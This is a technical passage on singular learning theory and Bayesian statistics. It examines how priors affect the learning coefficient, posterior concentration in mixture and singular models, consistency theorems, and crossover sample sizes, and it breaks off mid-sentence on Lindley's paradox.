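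For many models, Jeffreys' prior does not exist. In y = (a + b)x + noise and y = abx + noise, every parameter value has a direction in which the function stays constant, so the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero everywhere and the prior cannot be normalized. Networks with ReLU units have the same problem because doubling the weights entering a unit and halving those leaving it does not change the output.

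### A spare component in a mixture

The most-studied change of λ by a prior occurs in mixture models, which describe a population as a blend of several groups. Let the model have two components,

(1 − π)·p(x | θ₁) + π·p(x | θ₂),

where each θ consists of r numbers, and suppose that the data really come from a single component with parameter θ*. The usual prior on the weights is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution. For two components, its density is proportional to π^(α−1)(1 − π)^(α−1). With α = 1 this is uniform, with a smaller α it favours weights near 0 or 1, and with a larger α it favours an even split.

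The model can reproduce the true distribution in two ways. If π = 0 and θ₁ = θ*, the spare component has no weight, so θ₂ can take any value. If θ₁ and θ₂ both equal θ*, the two components are identical, so π can take any value.

Both ways require the average parameter (1 − π)θ₁ + πθ₂ to equal θ*. This imposes r ordinary constraints, which contribute r/2 to λ. Emptying a component also requires its weight π to be close to zero. K grows like π², so π must be below about √ε. Under the Dirichlet prior, the probability of this is of order ε^(α/2), which adds another α/2 to λ.

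Merging also requires the difference δ = θ₂ − θ₁ to be small, but less strictly. If the two components move apart while their average stays fixed, the first-order effects of δ cancel, and the density changes only by an amount of order ‖δ‖². K is of the order of the square of that change, ‖δ‖⁴, so δ can be as large as ε^(1/4) in each of its r directions. This adds r/4 to the learning coefficient. Jin carries out this calculation for normal components with known covariance. The argument requires that no shift in the average parameter can reproduce the second-order change in the density caused by δ.

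When both π and δ are small, K is comparable to the squared error in the average parameter plus π²‖δ‖⁴. The second part is a crossing, with one arm for emptying and one for merging, and the Dirichlet distribution supplies a power-law prior across the first arm. The product rule gives

λ = r/2 + min(α/2, r/4).

As α increases from zero, λ increases linearly until α = r/2 and then stays constant. The posterior concentrates where the spare component is empty if α is below r/2, and where the components have merged if α is above it. Watanabe describes this as a phase transition because both λ and the set of parameters that supports the limiting posterior differ between the two sides of the critical value.

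Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models* (2011), reached the same threshold by a different method. Their theorem allows a different Dirichlet parameter for each component. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) states that the expected posterior weight of the extra components tends to zero if the largest of these parameters is below half the number of parameters per component. If the smallest is above that value, two or more components tend to merge and keep non-negligible weights. *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021) adds that Rousseau and Mengersen proved no definite result for equality but conjectured that the posterior has no stable limit there. In the formula above, the two terms are equal at that point and m rises to 2, so the posterior weights of the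 two arms do not differ by a power of n.

The same survey includes simulations with one parameter per component, where the threshold is 0.5. With 300 observations, the posterior for the number of clusters concentrated on three once α was near or below 0.5, and lowering α further made little difference.

Away from the threshold, the odds that a superfluous component empties rather than merges with another grow like n^(r/4 − α/2). At ten thousand observations, this factor is 100 with four parameters per component and α = 1. It is only 1.6 with two parameters per component and α = 0.9, although the theorem implies emptying in both cases as n grows. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) recommends α = ½ as a setting under which superfluous components should vanish, and warns that the choice still affects results at finite sample sizes. For components with a single parameter, such as a Poisson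 distribution, ½ is exactly the critical value, so the recommendation applies only to components with at least two parameters.

A spare component that empties in the limit can still contain observations at finite n. According to the survey, the extra weights shrink at the rate n^(−1/2), which corresponds to about √n observations, or 100 out of 10,000. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) therefore looks for stronger limits on α, so that unsupported components receive no observations. A rough calculation shows why α has to be so small. On the emptying arm, the posterior density of π is approximately proportional to π^(α−1) up to about 1/√n. The probability that π is below 1/n, where the component's expected number of observations is less than one, is then about n^(−α/2). At n = 10,000 this is 16% for α = 0.4 and 95% for α = 0.01.

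*Repulsive Mixtures* (2012) develops priors that discourage merging by making similar component locations less likely. If such a prior falls to zero like ‖δ‖^ν as two components approach each other, merging's contribution to the learning coefficient rises from r/4 to (r + ν)/4, and the critical α rises to (r + ν)/2.

Dirichlet process mixtures, which place no limit on the number of components, need no such tuning. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (2026) proves a counterpart of the emptying result without any condition on the process's concentration parameter α. This is consistent with the finite case, because the Dirichlet process is the limit of symmetric Dirichlet priors on M weights with parameter α/M, which falls below any fixed threshold as M grows.

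Jin's result for mixtures assumes a smooth, strictly positive prior. In a model with more types of people than the population has, each absent type adds ½ to the learning coefficient and each duplicate adds r/4, where r is the number of outcomes in which types can differ. The agent therefore learns the true number of types if r is three or more, fills the model with duplicates if r is one, and has no preference if r is two. Jin remarks that this holds for every smooth, strictly positive prior, whereas Rousseau and Mengersen's conclusions depend on the Dirichlet parameter α. But among symmetric Dirichlet priors, only the one with α = 1 has a density that is both finite and positive where a weight is zero. Jin's assumption therefore excludes the small values of α that the mixture literature recommends, so the result doesn't contradict the findings above.

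### Priors that leave out the best parameters

A prior can also give no mass to the optimal set or its surroundings. Then v(ε) is zero for small ε, the zeta function has no pole, and λ is undefined. When Troiani and Murfet state Watanabe's theorem, they explicitly make the necessary assumption that, for every positive ε, the prior gives positive probability to parameters with K between 0 and ε.

The formula still applies if we restrict the parameter set to the prior's support and measure K from its minimum there. Suppose the true slope in y = ax + noise is zero, but the prior is uniform between 0.1 and 1. The best available slope is 0.1, where K is 0.005 before subtracting the minimum. Excluding the true slope therefore adds 0.005 per observation to the free energy, or 50 units at n = 10,000, far more than any term in log n. It also changes the learning coefficient λ from ½ to 1, because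 just above the minimum K now increases linearly, as 0.1·(a − 0.1), instead of quadratically, so the prior mass within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε.

A prior that excludes some of the optimal parameters can change λ even when the best achievable fit stays the same. For K = w₁²w₂⁴ with a uniform prior on a square around the origin, λ is ¼ because K is so flat near the line w₂ = 0. If the prior excludes all parameters with |w₂| below one half, the remaining parameters with w₁ = 0 still fit perfectly, but λ rises to ½.

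Other priors give some mass to every neighbourhood of the truth but have no finite λ. One example is a prior density for the slope a that is proportional to e^(−1/|a|) and set to zero at a = 0. This density is smooth, but it vanishes at zero faster than any power of a. If we ignore sampling noise, the largest contribution to the evidence comes from slopes near n^(−1/3), where the sum of the misfit term, na²/2, and the prior term, 1/|a|, is smallest. The free energy therefore grows like 1.5·n^(1/3), which is 32 at n = 10,000, compared with 4.6 under the uniform prior. The posterior still converges to the true slope, but the penalty is no longer logarithmic. Watanabe's conditions exclude this prior because near zero it is not the product of an analytic function and a positive smooth one.

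### How weak is the condition?

Researchers who accept the theorem disagree about how restrictive its condition on the prior is. Proponents of singular learning theory say that λ does not depend on the prior under very weak non-vanishing conditions. Critics reply that a smooth, positive density over the parameters is already a strong assumption, and that its popularity does not make it sensible.

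The critics first consider models in which each parameter gives a different function. A smooth density then spreads a total probability of one over a continuum of hypotheses, so any small neighbourhood of the truth receives very little. For a regular model with a million parameters, the penalty (d/2) log n is 4.6 million at ten thousand observations. The critics argue that a prior meant as a serious statement of belief would give simple hypotheses a share of probability that does not shrink as the number of alternatives grows, and that it would probably not be continuous or differentiable over the parameters. For example, it could give each computable function a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the function's shortest program. The free-energy penalty for a function with a 1,000-bit program would then be at most 693 at any sample size. Like the spike-and-slab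 prior, this prior puts positive probability on individual functions, so the penalty stops growing and λ is zero for each of them.

Critics accept that the smooth prior does better in singular models. When many parameters implement the same function, that function receives their combined prior mass, so a uniform prior over parameters gives a non-uniform prior over functions. The critics see the theory as mostly a way to calculate how non-uniform it is. Proponents consider this a common misconception. They answer that redundant parameters were well known before the theory, and that the theory is interesting because of the local shape of the singularities and the abrupt changes this shape produces during learning.

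The proponents' description is mathematically fair for the uniform and truncated Gaussian priors usually put on network weights. But the condition excludes many priors that statisticians have designed for particular purposes, such as selecting variables or emptying spare components.

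## What unlimited data settle and what they leave to the prior

The idea that data eventually override the prior is much older than singular learning theory. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) traces the first such result to Laplace. Several twentieth-century theorems made the idea precise, some for beliefs about parameters and others for predictions of future data. In a regular model, both converge together, but in a singular model, predictions can converge while the prior still determines part of the belief about the parameters.

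### The classical theorems

Joseph Doob proved the most general of these results in 1949. Suppose the true parameter is a random draw from the analyst's prior, and the data are independent draws from the corresponding distribution. If different parameters always give different distributions, the posterior concentrates around the true parameter with probability one. The version in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) does not require smoothness or limit the number of dimensions.

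Doob's theorem guarantees posterior consistency only for a set of true parameters that has prior probability one, as *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) points out. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls this a major drawback because the theorem does not identify the exceptions. In the model y = abx + noise, many pairs (a, b) give the same slope ab, so the theorem can apply only to the slope. The optimal parameters form a cross only when the true slope is zero. A uniform prior gives that slope probability zero, so it can be an exception to the guarantee.

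Lorraine Schwartz closed this gap in 1965. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains that her theorem guarantees convergence at a particular truth under two conditions. The prior must give positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the truth, and statistical tests must be able to separate the truth from distant alternatives. The first condition means that v(ε) is positive for every ε above zero. Any positive prior density on the square satisfies this condition, even when the true slope is zero.

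In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who watch the same sequence of events and each update their own prior. If the second person gives positive probability to every event that the first does, then the first is certain that their two forecasts of the whole future will become arbitrarily close. The theorem does not involve parameters, so it applies unchanged to singular models.

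For regular models with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem also gives the shape of the posterior. If the prior density is continuous and positive at the true parameter, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance equal to the inverse Fisher information divided by n. This limit does not depend on the prior. In the straight-line regression with 10,000 data points, the posterior standard deviation of the slope is about 0.01. If the estimated slope is ½, replacing a flat prior with a standard normal one moves the posterior mean by 0.00005, or 0.5% of that standard deviation. The theorem fails for singular models because the set of optimal parameters has no single centre and the Fisher information has no inverse.

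All these theorems assume that the model contains the true distribution. Robert Berk dropped that assumption in 1966 and proved that the posterior concentrates on the parameters with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. When there are many such parameters, Berk's theorem does not determine how the posterior divides its weight among them.

### The standard objections

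The Blackwell–Dubins condition requires two people to agree about what is possible. Suppose one analyst has a uniform prior on a coin's bias, while another puts probability ½ on the coin being exactly fair and spreads the rest uniformly. If the coin is fair, both analysts' forecasts for the next toss approach ½, but the first always gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly ½, while the second becomes almost certain of it. *Essays on Learning and Induction* weakens the Blackwell–Dubins condition and finds a "Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law", under which opinions either merge or move as far apart as possible. In the coin example, the analysts' opinions merge if the coin is biased and polarise if it is fair.

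Another objection is that the theorems don't limit how much data it takes for the prior's influence to fade. Suppose an analyst is as confident that a coin is fair as if they had already seen a million heads and a million tails. After 10,000 tosses with 7,000 heads, they give the next head a probability of 50.1%, against 70% for someone who started with a uniform prior. If 70% of tosses keep landing heads, the gap falls to 0.2 percentage points only after 200 million tosses. A prior more concentrated around fairness would take longer to overcome, and the theorems don't limit how concentrated it can be.

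David Freedman showed in 1963 that convergence can also fail altogether when there are infinitely many unknowns. In one of his examples, the data are whole numbers with an unknown distribution, and the truth is a geometric distribution with parameter ¼. His prior gives positive probability to every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth, yet the posterior concentrates on the geometric distribution with parameter ¾. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found a similar failure in estimating the centre of an unknown symmetric distribution. These examples don't contradict Doob's theorem, because the set of truths at which convergence fails has prior probability zero. Such failures don't arise in the finite-dimensional models of singular learning theory, where an ordinary prior satisfies Schwartz's condition.

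Philosophers dispute how much a Bayesian should be reassured by a convergence guarantee that holds with probability one under the Bayesian's own prior. Gordon Belot argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that such theorems make a form of arrogance mandatory, since every agent must be certain of reaching the truth. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) describes a tradition, with Freedman among its founders, that instead treats convergence to the truth as a requirement and judges priors by whether their posteriors meet it.

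### Predictions converge and parameters need not

Two analysts who put positive densities on the same compact set of network weights agree about which events are possible, so their forecasts of future data from the training distribution merge as data accumulate, although their beliefs about the weights can still differ no matter how much data they see.

In the model y = (a + b)x + noise, the data inform only the sum a + b. At every sample size, the posterior for a given the sum is the same as the prior for a given the sum. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) states the general rule for what economists call partially identified models. The data may still restrict a indirectly, through the sum. For example, if a and b both lie between −1 and 1 and their sum is 1.5, then a must be at least 0.5.

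Suppose the true sum is zero, so the posterior concentrates on the line b = −a. Under the uniform prior, the probability that a is more than ½ away from zero tends to 50%. With normal priors of standard deviation ½, cut off at the edges of the square, this probability tends to 15%.

*Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) contrasts this with identified models, where the data often remove the prior's influence. It addresses the problem by drawing conclusions about the whole set of parameters compatible with the data, which requires no prior on the unidentified part. In the sum example, this would give the line but not the parameter's position on it.

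### The parameters that keep the posterior's weight

Jin refines Berk's theorem for singular models by proving that the posterior concentrates on the optimal parameters with the smallest local learning coefficient, which can be only part of the optimal set. For any open region containing all of these parameters, there is a positive number ε such that, with probability one, the posterior mass outside the region is at most n^(−ε) for all large n. These parameters form the smallest closed set for which this holds, and the set is the same for any smooth, strictly positive prior.

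The theorem assumes the conditions behind the free energy formula, including the variance condition, and that all optimal parameters give the same predictions on the data. A smooth positive prior changes the evidence from a neighbourhood by at most a constant factor. Sampling noise can change it by a larger factor on a particular dataset, but the law of the iterated logarithm limits that factor to a power of log n. A difference in the exponent of n eventually outweighs both effects as n grows.

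For K = w₁²w₂⁴, for example, the learning coefficient is ¼ on the line w₂ = 0 and ½ on the rest of the line w₁ = 0. The posterior mass near the line w₁ = 0, away from the crossing, therefore shrinks to zero like n^(−1/4).

If several distributions fit the truth equally well but make different predictions, sampling noise determines which one the posterior favors, as in the trapezoid example. Jin shows that, with finitely many such distributions, the posterior never settles on one. Almost surely, the posterior probability of each comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again. The learning coefficient still determines which parameters the posterior favors among those that give the same distribution.

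### Ties between regions

When two regions have the same λ and m, their posterior odds depend on constant factors, including the prior density, and do not grow or shrink as a power of n or log n.

In y = abx + noise with a true slope of ½, the optimal set has two branches, one where a and b are both positive and one where both are negative. Changing both signs doesn't change the likelihood, so if the prior is four times as dense on the positive branch as at the mirror-image points on the negative branch, the positive branch gets 80% of the posterior at every sample size.

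Geometry also contributes to the constants. For isolated optimal parameters, and with sampling noise left out, the limiting weights are proportional to

φ(wᵢ) / √det Hᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the curvature matrix of K at wᵢ. *A variational framework for modal estimation* (2026) derives this formula for a uniform density. A minimum whose curvature determinant is four times as large gets half the weight, because fewer nearby parameters fit well, and a prior twice as dense there makes up the difference.

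A similar formula holds when the optimal parameters form a smooth curve or surface, but it uses only the curvature of K in directions perpendicular to it. *Laplace Asymptotics near Stratified Minimum Sets* (2026) credits Hwang with the formulation in terms of limiting probability distributions. The paper extends the method to optimal sets made of pieces with different dimensions, but the user has to supply and check a description of K near each piece.

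With sampling noise included, the limit is usually random. In Watanabe's limiting posterior, the weight of each point u on the resolved optimal set is its share of the double integral that determines the constant-order term, so it depends on both the prior and the limiting Gaussian noise ξ(u). As n grows, the posterior concentrates closer to the optimal set, but the noise along that set stays the same size relative to K.

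A small model makes the size of this effect clear. Let

y = a(x₁ cos b + x₂ sin b) + noise,

where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs, a lies between −1 and 1, and b lies between 0 and π. The parameter b chooses a direction in the input space and a sets the strength of the effect. If the true effect is zero, K = ½a², so every direction is optimal when a = 0, with λ = ½ and m = 1. Let the prior on a be uniform and independent of b, and write h(b) for the prior density of the direction. For large n, the posterior density of the direction is proportional to

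h(b) · e^(ξ(b)²/2),

where ξ(b) measures how strongly the noise happens to correlate with direction b and has a standard normal distribution for each b. The data therefore multiply the prior by a random factor. The ratio of this factor between the most and least favoured directions exceeds 2 in half of all datasets and 20 in one dataset out of twenty. These frequencies are the same at a billion data points as at a million. A prior that makes one direction a thousand times as probable as another will usually keep its preference.

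### The constant in Bayes factors

The Bayes factor between two models is the ratio of their evidences. If both models contain the truth and their learning coefficients differ, the Bayes factor eventually favors the model with the lower coefficient, for any smooth positive priors within the models. If the coefficients and multiplicities are equal, the priors can determine its limit. Jin gives the simplest case, in which two models differ only in their priors and have a single optimal parameter. The Bayes factor then converges to the ratio of the two prior densities at that parameter.

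The same happens when an analyst asks whether b is needed at all in y = (a + b)x + noise. The restricted model sets b = 0, and the true slope is ½. Both models have λ = ½ and m = 1. In the restricted model, the slope has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, with density 0.5 at the true value. In the full model, a and b each have a uniform prior between −1 and 1, which gives their sum a density of 0.375 there. If the two models start with even odds, the posterior probability of the restriction tends to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.375), or 57%, as the data grow. If a and b in the full model range from −2 to 2 instead, that probability tends to 70%. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* also notes that in comparisons of this kind, the data can neither fully refute nor fully support the restriction.

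Jin applies the result to a learner who uses one model at a time and switches when the Bayes factor for the other model exceeds a threshold. If both models are correct, the learner ends up with the one with the lower learning coefficient, for every threshold and starting point. If the coefficients are equal, the priors and the threshold can determine which model the learner ends up with.

### Inputs the data never cover

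Disagreement about parameters is harmless if the parameters give the same predictions wherever the model will operate. But K compares predictions only on inputs from the training distribution, so two optimal parameters can give different predictions on other inputs. Levine points out that a held-out test drawn from the same distribution cannot reveal this difference. In Levine's example, an agent trained in a game where the coin always lay at the right end of the level learned to move right instead of going to the coin.

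The redundant regression becomes such a case if a and b multiply separate inputs:

y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise.

Suppose a model predicts ax₁ + bx₂, the true sum a + b is 1, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training. As the data accumulate, all analysts whose priors allow this sum come to agree about inputs with x₁ = x₂. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the prediction is a, and its average still depends on the prior. If a and b have independent normal priors with mean zero and equal standard deviations, the average prediction is ½. If the standard deviation for a is three times that for b, it is 0.9. No amount of further training data with x₁ = x₂ will change either average.

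If the prior standard deviations are 1, the posterior for a keeps a standard deviation of 0.71 around its mean of ½, even with unlimited training data. An analyst who averages over the posterior can see this uncertainty, but someone who trains a single network and uses its one set of weights can't.

Jin proves that if two mechanisms fit the training data equally well but have different learning coefficients, the posterior eventually favours the one with the lower coefficient under any smooth positive prior. All such priors therefore lead to the same predictions on new inputs. The prior still matters among mechanisms that share the lowest coefficient. Jin concludes that it also still matters for an agent's beliefs about actions it has stopped taking, because the agent's data no longer test those beliefs.

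### The singular fluctuation

Besides λ, Watanabe's theory uses a second number, the singular fluctuation ν, which measures how much the log-probabilities of the data points vary across the posterior. To estimate it, one computes the posterior variance of each data point's log-probability, sums these variances over the sample and halves the total. Averaged over datasets, this estimate tends to ν as n grows. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν and λ are both d/2.

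*Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) lists how the two numbers enter the expected losses. Relative to the loss of the best parameter, to order 1/n, they are:

| Quantity | Expected difference |
|---|---|
| Loss on new data, predictions averaged over the posterior | λ/n |
| Loss on new data, one parameter drawn from the posterior | (λ + ν)/n |
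| Loss on the training data, predictions averaged over the posterior | (λ − 2ν)/n |

Like λ, ν does not depend on the choice of resolution map. But an ordinary prior can change ν, because ν is an average over the limiting posterior and the prior sets the weights in that average.

In the model with an unknown direction, for example, a prior that puts nearly all its mass close to one direction makes the model behave like a regression with a single slope, and ν is close to ½. If the prior is uniform over directions, numerical integration gives ν ≈ 0.70. The learning coefficient is ½ in both cases. The expected loss of a single randomly drawn parameter therefore exceeds the lowest possible loss by about 1.0/n under the concentrated prior and 1.2/n under the uniform one.

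Averaging the predictions removes this difference. A parameter drawn from a more spread-out posterior makes more varied predictions, which adds ν/n to its expected loss. Averaging lowers the loss by half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, and the expected value of that reduction is also ν/n, which leaves λ/n. Watanabe shows that the two amounts are equal by integrating by parts over the Gaussian process ξ, which shows that the posterior's expected tendency to follow the noise equals its expected variance.

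The cancellation holds for the mean over datasets. On an individual dataset, the coefficient of 1/n can depend on the prior. It also requires the ordinary posterior. If one raises the likelihood to a power β before multiplying by the prior, the expected excess loss of the averaged prediction becomes

(λ − ν)/(nβ) + ν/n,

and ν drops out only when β = 1. With any other β, a smooth positive prior can affect the mean generalisation loss at order 1/n.

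An analyst can correct the training loss without knowing ν in advance. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) proved that the gap between training and generalisation error is proportional to a difference between two training errors, which the analyst can compute from the data. The later criterion WAIC adds an estimate of 2ν/n to the training loss, so its expected value matches the generalisation loss to order 1/n under any prior the theory allows. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) uses the same variance to compare several kinds of singular model, sampling each posterior at seven values of β between 0.25 and 2.

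### How slowly the posterior can concentrate

Jin's theorem gives a rate of posterior concentration when parts of the optimal set have different learning coefficients. When the coefficients are equal and only the multiplicities differ, the posterior can still concentrate on one part, but the odds in favor of that part grow only like a power of log n.

For K = a²b², λ is ½ everywhere on the cross, but m is 2 at the crossing and 1 elsewhere. Jin proves that the posterior converges to the crossing in a correctly specified model of this form. The posterior mass where a exceeds a fixed ρ shrinks at least as fast as a constant times log(1/ρ)/log n.

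One can calculate the actual share by integration if a and b have a uniform prior between 0 and 1 and K stands in for the sampled loss. The total evidence for large n is again 0.443(log n + 1.96)/√n. The same integral over the small square where a and b are both below ρ is 0.443(log n + 1.96 − 4 log(1/ρ))/√n. The share of the posterior outside the small square is therefore

4 log(1/ρ) / (log n + 1.96).

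At n = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.1, this is 9.21/15.78, or 58%. The next table includes K = w₁²w₂⁴, also under a uniform prior on the unit square. For this K, the learning coefficients differ, and the posterior concentrates on the line w₂ = 0.

| n | K = a²b²: posterior share with a or b above 0.1 | K = w₁²w₂⁴: posterior share with w₂ above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 82% | 45% |
| 10⁶ | 58% | 14% |
| 10⁸ | 45% | 4.4% |
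| 10¹² | 31% | 0.4% |

For a²b², reducing the share of the posterior outside the small square to 10% would take about 10³⁹ data points. At any realistic sample size, much or most of the posterior lies along the arms, where the prior density still sets the relative weights. For example, a prior density proportional to 1 + 9a is smooth and positive, and varies by at most a factor of ten across the whole square. At a million data points, this prior puts 62% of the posterior on the arm where b is near zero, 14% on the other arm and 24% near the crossing. With this prior, reducing the share outside the small square to 10% would take about 10¹⁰² data points.

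## When prior preferences outweigh the learning coefficient

A difference in learning coefficients eventually outweighs any fixed prior preference between two regions of parameters. This takes only a few hundred observations in some models, but more than any experiment could collect in others.

### The odds between two regions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, divide the parameter space into regions and apply the free energy formula to each one. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to its prior mass V times its own evidence, computed with the prior rescaled to a total of one inside the region. Dividing the shares of two regions and taking logarithms gives

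log posterior odds of region 1 over region 2 = n(L₂ − L₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁) log n + log(V₁/V₂) + C.

L₁ and L₂ are the lowest losses in the two regions. C collects the remaining constants, which come from the local geometry, the sampling noise and the shape of the prior inside each region. If the multiplicities differ, there is also a term (m₁ − m₂) log log n.

At n = 10,000, a loss advantage of 0.001 per observation contributes 10 to the log odds, and an advantage of ½ in the learning coefficient contributes 4.6. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 contribute 6.9 at every sample size.

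The prior mass V depends on where one draws a region's boundary. Adding badly fitting parameters to region 1 raises V₁, but it lowers C by the same amount, because those parameters contribute almost nothing to the evidence. The prior therefore matters through its density close to the best parameters. A region's prior volume enters only at constant order and does not affect λ. In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet uses the same decomposition to correct the common reading that the posterior prefers regions with a lot of prior volume.

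When the losses differ, the data overcome a prior preference quickly. If the better region has a loss advantage of 0.01 per observation, prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against it delay its dominance of the posterior by about 700 observations. Chen and colleagues tested the free energy formula on a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Its main solutions place the weight vectors at the corners of regular polygons. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon but a higher learning coefficient, 8.5 compared with 7. The formula predicts that the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon near n = 600. When they sampled the posterior under standard normal priors, the change occurred between 600 and 700. They trust the comparison less below 400 observations and note that the constants can matter at low n.

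### Crossover sample sizes

If the losses and multiplicities are equal, the odds in favour of the region with the lower coefficient are a constant times n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference between the two coefficients. Suppose that the prior and the other constants together put the odds at A to 1 against this region. The odds become even at the crossover sample size

n = A^(1/Δλ).

| Δλ | Crossover at 10 to 1 against | Crossover at 1,000 to 1 against |
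|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| ½ | 100 | 10⁶ |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4 |

The last row shows that a prior preference of 1,000 to 1 has little effect when Δλ is 5, but it is not a literal prediction. For an ordinary prior, a region whose coefficient is 5 or more has at least ten parameters, and the free energy formula can't be accurate with four observations.

When Δλ is small, the crossover is very sensitive to the constants. For Δλ = ½, a tenfold error in any constant changes the crossover a hundredfold, so the two learning coefficients alone are not enough to estimate even its order of magnitude.

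The crossover can come late even when Δλ is large, because the prior odds in a large model can also be extreme. Suppose the prior density of each of 1,000 independent weights is twice as high in one region as in the other. The log prior odds are then about 693, and with Δλ = 50 the crossover comes at about a million observations.

Murfet says in the same comments that whether the asymptotics are valid "is an empirical question". He was pleasantly surprised by how well the formula worked at low n in the polygon experiment, but considers it open whether the formula gives useful insight into larger models at the dataset sizes used for language models.

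### Ability and circumstances

One can calculate the constants for Jin's worker, whose model of her ability q and her circumstances c has

K = ½q²[(c − d)² + (q − c)²],

with coefficient ½ on the line q = 0, where she blames her ability, and 1 at the point q = c = d, where she blames her circumstances. Let d = ½, give q and c uniform priors between 0 and 1, and leave out the sampling noise.

Near the line, q is small, so K is approximately ½q²[(c − ½)² + c²]. Integrating e^(−nK) over q leaves

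√(π/2n) / √((c − ½)² + c²),

and integrating this over c gives 2.393/√n. Near the point, q² is approximately ¼, so K is approximately ⅛[(c − ½)² + (q − c)²]. This is an ordinary two-dimensional bowl, and its integral is 8π/n, or 25.1/n. The odds in favour of blaming her ability are therefore

(2.393/√n) / (25.1/n) = 0.095√n.

The odds reach 1 at about n = 110. Jin notes that the prior affects the odds only through the ratio of its densities at the point and along the line. If the worker's prior is 100 times as dense around the point, the odds become 0.00095√n and don't reach 1 until n is about 1.1 million. With ten thousand observations of her career, she would still consider her circumstances about ten times as likely an explanation as her ability.

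The figure of 110 is rough because the two regions overlap at that sample size. After integrating over c, the posterior density of q falls steadily from q = 0, with no second peak at ½. If we take q = ¼ as the boundary between the two explanations, numerical integration puts 54% of the posterior below it, so the estimate of even odds is still fairly close. At 1.1 million observations, the regions are well separated, and the next correction changes the odds by less than 1%.

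Sampling noise multiplies the odds by a random factor whose distribution approaches a fixed limit as n grows. If that factor favours the point by three to one, the second crossover moves from n = 1.1 million to about n = 10 million.

Jin also considers a version in which small departures from d matter less. The two squares in the brackets become the powers (c − d)^(2k) and (q − c)^(2k). The line keeps its coefficient of ½, and the point's coefficient falls to 1/k. With k = 2 the coefficients are equal, and under the uniform prior the odds for the line settle at about 0.63. With k = 3 the worker should eventually blame her circumstances, but Δλ is only 1/6. If her prior is 100 times as dense along the line as around the point, the crossover is 100⁶, or a trillion, times as large as under the uniform prior. The limit theorem is still correct, but she couldn't see enough data in her career to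 reach the belief it predicts.

### Trading prior width against data

The scale of a prior can matter even more than a preference between regions. Consider the regression

y = w₁w₂⋯w_D x + noise,

in which the slope is a product of D weights and its true value is zero. K is ½(w₁w₂⋯w_D)². Suppose each weight has a uniform prior between −s and s. Writing wᵢ = s·vᵢ, where each vᵢ is uniform between −1 and 1, gives

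nK = (n·s^(2D)) · ½(v₁v₂⋯v_D)².

The sample size and the prior width appear only in the combination n·s^(2D). Multiplying the width by s therefore has the same effect as multiplying the sample size by s^(2D).

This equivalence still holds with sampling noise. If the inputs in the sample have a mean square of one, the noise enters the log-likelihood as √n times the product of the weights times a standard normal variable. The change of scale turns √n into √(n·s^(2D)), so the evidence still depends on n and s only through n·s^(2D).

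With ten weights, halving the prior width divides the effective amount of data by 2²⁰, or about a million. If the weights are measured in units of each prior's width, the posterior after a million observations is about the same as the one the wider prior would give after a single observation.

The learning coefficient does not register any of this. For every width, λ is ½ and m is 10. Bhattacharya and colleagues derive an exact formula for the noise-free evidence in such cases, where all coordinates have the same exponent. Evaluating it for ten weights and a million observations gives the following free energies:

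| Prior width s | Equivalent data at width 1 | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | below 0.0001 |
| 1 | 10⁶ | 0.18 |
| 2 | 10¹² | 2.1 |
| 4 | 10¹⁸ | 5.7 |

At a million observations, the growing terms alone, ½ log n − 9 log log n, would give −16.7. This is impossible, because a negative value would require the noise-free evidence to exceed one. A product of ten numbers below one is usually tiny, so about 87% of the mass of the width-1 prior has K below one millionth. The observations therefore rule out only a small part of the prior, and the asymptotic formula does not yet apply.

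The same exchange holds for any regression model in which multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the output by s^D, provided the true function is zero. Networks with D layers of linear or ReLU units and no bias terms scale this way.

The exchange between prior width and data fails if the true slope is not zero. If all ten weights must lie between −½ and ½, their product is at most 1/1,024, so no amount of data will lead to a slope of ½. Normal priors do not exclude any slope, but they can make one improbable. When the true slope is 1, one solution sets all ten weights to 1. Reducing the prior standard deviation from 1 to ½ lowers the log prior density there by 8.1. This solution fits much better than predicting zero, by an average of ½ in log likelihood per observation, so about 16 more observations make up for the narrower prior. When the competing parameters fit equally well, making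 up for it takes about a million times as much data.

### Wide priors and Lindley's paradox

For a single weight, the combination is n·s², which is the source of the disagreement between Bayesian and classical tests that the statistician Dennis Lindley described in 1957.

Suppose an analyst compares a model whose slope is zero with one whose slope has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation s. There are 10,000 observations, and the estimated slope is 0.03, three standard errors from zero. A classical test gives a p-value of 0.0027 and rejects the zero slope. The Bayes factor in favour of the zero slope is

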